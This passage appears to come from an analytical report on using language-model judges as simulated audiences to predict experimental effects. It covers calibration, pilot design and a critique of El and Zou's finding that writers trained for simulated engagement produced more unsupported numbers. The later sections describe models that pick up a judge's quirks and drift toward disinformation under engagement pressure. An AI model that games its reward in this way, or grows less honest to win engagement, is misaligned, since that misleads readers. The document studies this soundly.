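The accuracy of a predicted effect also depends on whether it is measured as a relative change or in percentage points. If the real click rate falls from 1.0% to 0.9% and the model predicts a fall from 0.5% to 0.45%, the model has predicted the correct relative change of 10%, but half of the change in percentage points.

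Most importantly, the studies averaged different things. Hut and Masoero measured the error in each test, while Persson and colleagues compared average effects over 417 tests. Suppose the real effect is −0.1 points in each of two tests, and a model predicts −1.0 in one and +0.9 in the other. Its average prediction is −0.05, half the real effect, although each prediction is about ten times the size of the real effect. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model.

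Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we can't say which caused the difference. A validator therefore can't apply a correction factor from one setup to another. For example, dividing El and Zou's excess win rates by the Amazon error would be meaningless, because forced choices between two posts are on yet another scale.

### Experiments in social science

The most favourable evidence on predicted effects comes from survey experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as simulated participants who had seen the different messages, then compared the average answers.

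The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 over a slightly different count of 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so the model can't simply have been reproducing results from that data.

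GPT-4 also got the sizes wrong here, predicting effects about twice as big as the real ones, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz. The exaggeration doesn't show up in a correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. If the factor is stable, a researcher can halve the predictions and get both the order and the sizes roughly right. A consistent exaggeration is therefore much less harmful than the errors at Amazon, where even the direction was in doubt.

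These experiments measured how people answered survey questions after reading something, which is closer to stated preference than to clicking or watching. Survey messages are often designed to change people's minds, so their effects may vary a lot, while the effects of two marketing banners may be almost the same. A correlation over hundreds of effects can also be high because the model predicts which topics move people, but a publisher needs to know which of two versions of the same story will do better.

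Results on a harder set of studies support this caution. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large studies comparing many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to taz, these studies included field experiments, where the outcome may be behaviour. We can't tell from the overall figure how much of the drop came from measuring behaviour and how much from comparing similar interventions.

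A model can match experts and still be inaccurate. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes. An editor's forecast may therefore be worth collecting alongside the model's.

### Do larger predicted effects mean larger real ones?

A publisher who plans to use a judge repeatedly needs to know whether its predicted effects track the real ones across many tests. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, calls this trial-level surrogacy. Persson, Schultzberg and their co-author defined a different kind of surrogacy, which concerns people within one test. A score can fully account for the effect in each test and still be useless across tests if an extra point means more clicks in some tests and fewer in others.

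Noise hides part of the relationship. Let R² be the squared correlation between the true effects on the score and on clicks. With noisy estimates of both, a researcher will observe about

observed R² = κ_S × κ_Y × R²

where κ_S and κ_Y are the shares of the variation in the two sets of estimates that reflect true differences. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. A weak observed relationship may therefore come from small experiments rather than a poor judge.

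Schultzberg applied this correction to 183 Upworthy tests, using gpt-4o-mini to rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The shares were 0.93 and 0.74, so noise was a minor problem, but the corrected R² was only 0.023, a correlation of about 0.15. This tested whether clarity predicts clicks, so it may be weak evidence about a judge that is asked to predict clicks directly. It does show that the wording of the question matters, because the clarity ratings were precise but almost useless for choosing headlines.

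An error that affects one version more than the other is more dangerous than a weak relationship. In an example by Schultzberg, a judge marks answers from a customer-service system as good or bad. It correctly marks 90% of the good answers from the old version and 87% of those from the new one. The new version is 2 percentage points better, but the judge's scores make it look 0.25 points worse, and collecting more answers would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

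### Running a human pilot

A pilot begins with past experiments because they add no cost. The validator should choose experiments that measured the same outcome, with a similar audience and similar kinds of change, and then keep the model, prompt, temperature and number of answers constant. Changing any of these settings later means repeating the calibration. About five to ten answers per version is a reasonable start, and Persson and colleagues found that most of the benefit of collecting multiple answers came from the first few.

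The validator should then fit the calibration function to the older experiments and predict the effects in the later ones. Plotting the observed effects against the predicted ones shows whether the size is right. A slope of 1 means that it is on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that the predictions are twice too large. The predictions should also beat three simple alternatives:

- no effect in any test
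- the average effect of similar changes in the past
- the same calibration function without the model's scores

If they don't, the publisher is better off running ordinary experiments. If they do, the next step is to show the new versions to a small random sample of real people and combine the result with the prediction. The usual way is to weight each estimate by its precision:

combined effect = (m / s_m² + h / s_h²) / (1 / s_m² + 1 / s_h²)

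Here m is the calibrated prediction, h is the pilot's result, and s_m and s_h are their standard errors. The value of s_m has to reflect how far the predictions missed in past tests. The simulation's own standard error is far too small because it leaves out the approximation error.

Suppose the model predicts a gain of 0.20 percentage points, and its past predictions typically missed by 0.20. A pilot with 10,000 impressions per headline and a click rate of about 1% shows a loss of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.14. The combined estimate is a gain of 0.03 with a standard error of about 0.12, so the publisher still doesn't know which headline is better and should continue the experiment. If the publisher had instead used the simulation's standard error of 0.02 for the prediction, the combined estimate would have been a gain of 0.195, because the pilot would have had almost no weight.

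To choose the size of the pilot, Persson and colleagues weigh its cost against the cost of a mistake:

L(n) = n × c + N × ℓ × Pr(|estimate − τ| > κ)

Here n is the number of people in the pilot, c the cost per person, N the number of people who will get the chosen version, and ℓ the loss per person from a serious mistake. A mistake is serious if the estimate differs from the true effect τ by more than κ. The best n minimizes L. A larger pilot is worthwhile when more people will get the chosen version, when a serious mistake would do more harm, or when the new version differs from anything in the past experiments. For a trivial change of a familiar kind, the best n may be zero.

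A simulation may also reduce the number of people a pilot needs. The researcher simulates a large number of people, then uses the pilot to measure and correct the average error in the simulated responses. This works only if the predictions reflect how real people's responses differ. If the simulation uses one generic reader who gives each headline a single score, the correction cancels that score and leaves the ordinary pilot result.

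Individual predictions can reduce variance by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real responses among people who saw the same version. If ρ is 0.7, the pilot needs about half as many people. If it is 0.2, the average for the digital twins described earlier, the pilot needs only 4% fewer. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when estimators of this kind improve precision and provides software to help divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

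After enough pilot tests, a publisher can set a rule for when to skip testing. Schultzberg proposes launching a version untested if the probability that it doesn't help is at most some limit, such as 10%, dropping it if the probability that it helps is at most 10%, and testing the rest. In an invented example with a fairly strong relationship (R² = 0.6), this rule launches 14% of versions, drops 6% and tests the other 80%. For the clarity ratings at Upworthy, a headline would have needed a lead of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the test, so all 183 would have needed testing.

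The publisher should still test a random share of the versions that the rule would launch or drop. Otherwise, new human results would come only from versions with middling predictions, and the publisher wouldn't find out if high scores stopped predicting more clicks.

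## Reading harm measurements that rest on a simulated audience

Some researchers use engagement judges to study whether competing for attention makes language models less honest. Such a study usually claims that training a model to please an audience changed what the model writes, and that the audience rewards the change. When the audience is simulated, the claim about rewards depends entirely on the judge, but the claim about the writing mostly doesn't. El and Zou's experiment with likes is a useful example because they published enough detail to separate the two claims.

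### The headline figures as votes and posts

In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, El and Zou report that a 7.5% engagement boost on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour. All three figures are for the same writer, Qwen3-8B, trained with "text feedback", a method in which the writer learns to reproduce the winning posts and to predict what each of the 20 personas thought about each pair of posts.

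The 7.5% is the margin above an even split, so the win rate was 57.5%. The 188.6% is a relative increase, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The test set had 1,024 news articles, so with one post per article, the number of these posts rose from about 17 to about 49. Promotion of harmful behaviour rose from 1.60% to 1.86%, a difference of two or three posts that could easily be chance.

(The abstract's other figures are harder to interpret, because they combine different training runs. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from a Llama model, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen.)

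El and Zou also trained Llama-3.1-8B to write posts, and they repeated the whole experiment with demographic profiles in place of the biographies. That second audience was another set of descriptions given to gpt-4o-mini, so it tests whether the result depends on the personas, not whether it holds for people. These are all eight social-media runs:

| Writer | Trained on | Personas | Win rate | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
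|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning posts | Biographies | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and thoughts | Biographies | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Winning posts | Biographies | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Winning posts and thoughts | Biographies | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen | Winning posts | Demographics | 52.4% | 2.70% | 2.38% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and thoughts | Demographics | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
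| Llama | Winning posts | Demographics | 55.1% | 5.86% | 4.39% |
| Llama | Winning posts and thoughts | Demographics | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

The win rate rose in all eight runs, but disinformation rose in only three and fell in five. For the biographies, the paper reports an average increase of 71.1%, calculated by averaging four percentage changes. Qwen's changes dominate that average because Qwen started from so few cases. If we average the rates themselves, disinformation rose from 4.72% to 5.23%, an 11% increase. With the demographic profiles, the average rate hardly changed (4.28% to 4.31%).

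The "before" columns also show how noisy these rates are. An untrained model has had no contact with either audience, so its rate should differ between them only by chance. Qwen's was 1.66% in one set of experiments and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%, so differences of one or two points can appear without any training. The standard deviations in the paper are mostly smaller than this because they come from running the harm scorer three times and don't include the variation between training runs.

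Qwen's rise after text feedback is too large to dismiss in this way. Its rate reached 4.79% with both audiences, about 2.2 times the average of its two untrained rates. An increase of about 120% summarises those two runs more fairly than 188.6%.

After text feedback, all four writers ended up near 5%, whether they started above or below it. Perhaps training pulled both models towards a style that gpt-4o-mini favours, and about 5% of posts in that style contain an unsupported number. In that case, whether training increases disinformation would depend on the writer's starting rate. Four runs are too few to establish this, but El and Zou could easily check it by scoring posts that an untrained gpt-4o-mini writes about the same articles.

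### What counted as disinformation

A separate model, OpenAI's gpt-4o, scored the harm. For disinformation, it checked whether the post made any quantitative claims that the source article didn't explicitly contain. In one of the paper's examples, the article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

This definition leaves out invented quotes and false accusations that contain no numbers. It also includes some true statements. One test article is about the tennis player Roger Federer, and a post that correctly added his age would count as disinformation if the article didn't mention it.

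The rate can also rise because a model uses numbers in more of its posts, even if the share of those posts with an error stays the same. Suppose 20% of the untrained model's posts contain a number and 8% of those have it wrong, which is 1.6% of all posts. If training raises the share of posts with numbers to 60%, the rate becomes 4.8%, close to what happened with Qwen. More readers would see a wrong number, so the harm would be real, but the model would not have learned to deceive. Reporting the error rate among posts that contain numbers would distinguish the two explanations.

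To check the scorer, El and Zou labelled 100 examples by hand, 20 for each of five kinds of harm. For disinformation on social media, their labels differed from gpt-4o's on two of the 20, one in each direction. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but 20 examples can't measure the small error rates that matter here. If h is the true share of bad posts, s the share of those that the scorer catches, and f the share of clean posts that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

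m = s × h + f × (1 − h)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0, Qwen's measured rates of 1.66% and 4.79% correspond to true rates of 1.8% and 5.3%, so disinformation nearly tripled. If f is instead 1%, the true rates are about 0.7% and 4.3%, nearly a sixfold increase. The increase is about 3.5 percentage points either way. When a harm is this rare, the percentage-point change is much more reliable than the relative change.

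The scorer for harmful encouragement did worse. It missed four of the ten posts that the human labels counted as harmful.

### What holds even if the judge is wrong

The harm score doesn't depend on the personas' choices. Qwen wrote more posts with unsupported numbers after text feedback, despite a prompt instructing it to stay faithful to the facts, and that finding holds even if gpt-4o-mini can't predict what people like. A company that trains a model to write for simulated readers could get the same result, whether or not the posts appeal to real people. El and Zou also point out that AI assistants may one day choose products on people's behalf. A simulated audience would then be realistic, because sellers would be writing for models.

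The paper has no control writer trained on posts picked at random from each pair, which it would also need to attribute the change to the judge's preferences. Fine-tuning a model on its own output can change its writing even when the selection is arbitrary, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself.

It's also unclear how far the judge rewarded the unsupported numbers. Suppose that every flagged post by the trained Qwen won its comparison, which is the most that these posts could contribute. They make up 4.79% of its posts, so the rest must still have won

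(57.51 − 4.79) / (100 − 4.79) = 55.4% of the time

At least two thirds of the gain in win rate therefore came from posts without a flagged number. The judge may have been responding to something else in the trained model's posts, with the extra numbers as a side effect. Comparing the win rates of flagged and unflagged posts would help settle this.

The paper supports the idea of a trade-off by correlating performance gains with increases in harm. It describes the correlation as strongly positive in 8 of 10 cases. But each case has only two trained versions of a model, plus the untrained version at zero. With so few points, a positive correlation shows little more than that performance and harm both went up.

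### From simulated votes to real readers

The claim that engagement rewards this change needs more than a simulated win rate. We can ask what a 57.5% win rate with the judge would mean for real readers, using the 72% accuracy of Opus 5.5 on headline pairs as an example. Let x be the share of pairs in which real readers prefer the trained model's post. If the judge is right in 72% of pairs, and its errors have nothing to do with which model wrote the post, then

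0.575 = 0.72x + 0.28(1 − x)

This gives x = 0.67. Random errors pull the measured win rate towards 50%, so real readers would prefer the trained model more often than the judge does.

Oddly, this reasoning implies a bigger real improvement when the judge is worse. In the tests on company tweets by Singh and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the tweet with more likes 57.1% of the time. Using that figure in place of 72% gives x = 1.03, so readers would prefer the trained model in 103% of pairs, which is impossible. The reasoning wrongly assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the training, in which the model learned what this judge picks.

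At the other extreme, the whole gain could come from the judge's biases that readers don't share. Suppose gpt-4o-mini favours posts that end with an upbeat question, readers don't care either way, and the writer learned to add one. The judge's figure would still be 57.5%, but real readers would be split evenly.

We can also calculate cases in between if we assume that differences in real appeal and in the judge's scores both follow normal distributions. An accuracy of 72% then corresponds to a correlation between the two of sin(0.22π), or about 0.64. A win rate of 57.5% means the trained model leads by about 0.19 standard deviations of the judge's score.

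| Where the lead comes from | Win rate with real readers |
|---|---|
| Real appeal, with judge errors equally likely on every pair | 67% |
| Real appeal, with judge errors mostly on close pairs | 62% |
| Real appeal and quirks, in proportion to their effect on the score | 55% |
| Only quirks that readers don't notice | 50% |
| Only quirks that readers dislike | Below 50% |

For the second row, the lead is 0.19 / 0.64 = 0.30 standard deviations of real appeal, which gives 62%. For the third, only 0.64² = 0.41 of that lead is real, which leaves 0.12 standard deviations and gives 55%.

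### Why training favours the quirks

The fraction 0.41 comes from the way training selects posts. Suppose a post's score is its real appeal plus an independent error. A post that outscores its rival will tend to have more appeal and a more favourable error, in proportion to the variance of each. With a correlation of 0.64, appeal accounts for 41% of the variance in scores, so on average 41% of the winner's lead comes from real appeal.

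Training the writer on posts that gpt-4o-mini picks averages out the judge's harmless random errors but reinforces its consistent ones. Posts that win through random variation in the judge's answers have nothing in common for the writer to learn, but if the judge consistently favours a certain style, thousands of winning posts will share it. The same judge then scores the result, so the learned bias counts as a success. Using 20 personas gives little protection if they all share that bias.

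Quirks may also be easier to learn than appeal, because a writer can add an exclamation mark to every post but has to judge each article separately to find what makes it interesting. We should expect a larger share of the gains to come from such habits as training continues. El and Zou trained their writers only briefly, with one pass over 1,024 articles and a choice between two posts for each, so it is less likely that none of the gain is real than it would be after long training.

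Text feedback may make the problem worse, because it also trains the writer to predict thoughts that gpt-4o-mini wrote. El and Zou acknowledge that the writer may be picking up the audience's style and that the audience may favour its own style. As a rough check, we can look at an additional experiment in which they trained gpt-4o-mini itself to write posts for the biographical personas. It gained 1.66 points when trained on winning posts alone and lost 1.00 with text feedback, while Qwen had gained 5.44 and 7.51 respectively. We would expect this if Qwen had gained by learning to write like gpt-4o-mini, since gpt-4o-mini already writes that way. But gpt-4o-mini also gained 8.08 points in the sales task, so matching its style can't explain all of the gains. Having a judge from another company score the same posts would be a more direct test.

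### The test with human buyers

The paper includes one test with people, for the sales task. El and Zou showed participants 49 pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama and one by the same model after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

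This is evidence against the idea that the gain comes only from quirks, at least for product descriptions. It is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the analysis treats the 925 choices as independent, when they came from 38 people and about 19 people judged each pair. If one description in a pair is obviously better, most of the 19 will choose it, and their answers will be little evidence about other products. The 95% interval would be about 53% to 59% if answers about the same pair were uncorrelated, but about 49% to 63% if their correlation were 0.2.

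The participants also stated a preference and didn't buy anything. More importantly for the argument about harm, the test can't show whether people reward misrepresentation. The scorer flagged 2.6% of this model's sales pitches, so we would expect only one or two misleading descriptions among the 49. The participants' preference for the trained model must have come almost entirely from descriptions the scorer would not have flagged.

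### Errors in both directions

El and Zou's simulation could exaggerate how strongly engagement rewards falsehood. Their social-media prompt gives the persona two posts without the article, so the persona can't tell that 80 deaths should be 78. Some real readers will have seen the story elsewhere, and others will read a correction in the replies. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated information, which might reduce the harm.

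The simulation could also understate the danger. Developers train models like gpt-4o-mini to avoid hostility, so the personas these models simulate may mark down an angry post that real people would share. In the tests on Spanish news, prompted models wrote almost no hateful replies, unlike real readers. If the judge tends to reject outraged posts, a writing model trained on its choices will learn to be pleasant, and the study will miss a harm that training on real likes would have produced.

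Evidence from real platforms makes this a serious possibility. Negative words raised click rates in Upworthy's headline tests, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified divisive content.

Both findings show that real audiences can reward socially harmful content with engagement, but not that they reward invented numbers, since negative headlines and divisive tweets can be accurate. A simulated audience could therefore reward fabrication more than real people do, and anger less. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out in a study that measures both harms.

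### Training and testing with real engagement

A direct replication would train the writer on real people's behaviour and then count the same harms. Meta has done the training part for advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past advertisements where the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and audience. They trained a model on these to predict which text got the higher click-through rate, and then trained a writer, AdLlama, to produce text that this model scored highly.

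A ten-week trial randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a language model trained to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.03). This is close to El and Zou's 7.5%, but it is a relative change in real clicks, such as a rise from 1.00% to 1.07%. The trial shows that training against a judge can increase real engagement when the judge has learned from people's behaviour.

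Even with this judge, Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for length because the writer tended to make its text too long, possibly because of a quirk in the scoring model. Advertisers could also edit or reject AdLlama's suggestions, and so had a chance to remove false claims before the ads ran. The study's headline results cover clicks and the number of texts that advertisers created, so they don't show whether the suggestions became less accurate. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar system that aims to beat the click rate of a human-written advertisement. Scoring the output of such systems for accuracy before and after training would provide much of the missing evidence without a new experiment on users.

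Live tests also show why a judge's persuasiveness ratings may not predict engagement. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a paper at the social-media conference ICWSM 2026, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three language models write advertisements for articles in *The Guardian*, some for a general audience and others tailored to women, men, young adults or older adults. GPT-4o rated the advertisements from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness and for faithfulness to the article. Those that introduced themes from outside the article, such as nostalgia for older readers, had the highest average score for persuasiveness (2.98) and the lowest for faithfulness (3.26). Those that selected suitable details from the article averaged 2.90 for persuasiveness and 3.77 for faithfulness.

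When the researchers ran advertisements for one of the articles on Meta's platforms, none of the tailored styles had a significant overall advantage, although GPT-4o's scores alone might suggest that less faithful text gets more engagement. Among older adults, adapting the tone to the audience significantly reduced engagement. In the researchers' survey of 800 people, 41.8% of women chose the general advertisement as the most appealing of four, but in the live test it had the lowest engagement rate among women, at 21%, compared with 25% to 27% for the tailored versions.

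This study is only weak evidence about harm. The researchers checked the advertisements by hand and excluded anything misleading, so they couldn't test whether false claims attract more engagement. Meta's system also chose which users within each test group saw an advertisement, so differences in engagement may reflect who saw it as well as its content.

Studies that use a simulated audience to measure benefits need the same scrutiny. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used 13,835 simulated users, also run by gpt-4o-mini, to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. News made up 1.1% of the users' actions in an ordinary feed. Adding two news posts to each 40-post feed raised this to 7.6%, and moving the two posts to the top raised it to 40.8%. The researchers compared only the effect of adding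 posts with a human experiment, which measured how much news people watched instead of likes or comments. The largest effect, from moving posts to the top, therefore has no human comparison. They also excluded simulated users who never acted, although people who never react are a large part of a real audience.

### Measuring harm per unit of real engagement

An experiment that could test El and Zou's claim would start with four versions of the same writer:

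- the untrained model
- a model trained on posts picked at random from each pair
- a model trained on gpt-4o-mini's picks
- a model trained on the picks of a judge fitted to real likes

Each version of the model writes one post about each of the same 1,000 new articles. Volunteers then scroll through a realistic feed that shows them a randomly chosen version of each post, which they are free to ignore. The feed must not rank posts by popularity, or early luck would affect how many people see each one. Fact-checkers who don't know which model wrote a post label its claims, separating false claims from true ones that weren't in the article. Because some posts will be false, volunteers need to agree in advance to seeing them and get corrections afterwards.

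Let E be the number of likes per 1,000 views and H the number of those views that go to a post with a false claim. For a trained model T and the untrained model U, the cost of engagement is

(H_T − H_U) / (E_T − E_U)

Suppose likes rise from 30 to 33 and misleading views from 17 to 48. Each additional like then comes with about ten additional misleading views. If likes don't rise, the ratio isn't useful, and the right conclusion is that the training caused harm without increasing engagement.

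The two parts of the ratio need different amounts of data. About 500 posts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false posts from 1.66% to 4.79% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 30 to 33 likes would take about 53,000 views per model, and more if reactions to the same post are correlated. Even then, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 1 to 5 likes, so the ratio could be between 6 and 34. The researchers should therefore report the changes in harm and engagement alongside the ratio. For harmful encouragement, detecting the rise from 1.60% to 1.86% would take about 39,000 posts per model.

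This comparison measures the overall effect of training, but not whether readers reward the false claims themselves. To test that, the researchers could take several hundred accurate posts and make a second version of each with only one number changed, such as a death toll. Showing each version to a random half of the volunteers would measure how the false number affects likes. The researchers could do the same with calm and angry wordings of the same facts.

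The researchers should also ask gpt-4o-mini's personas to rate these edited pairs, then compare how each change affects the personas' predicted like rates and the volunteers' likes. If a false number helps a post more with the personas than with the volunteers, training on the personas exaggerates the pressure to make things up. It understates the pressure to provoke if angry wording helps more with the volunteers.
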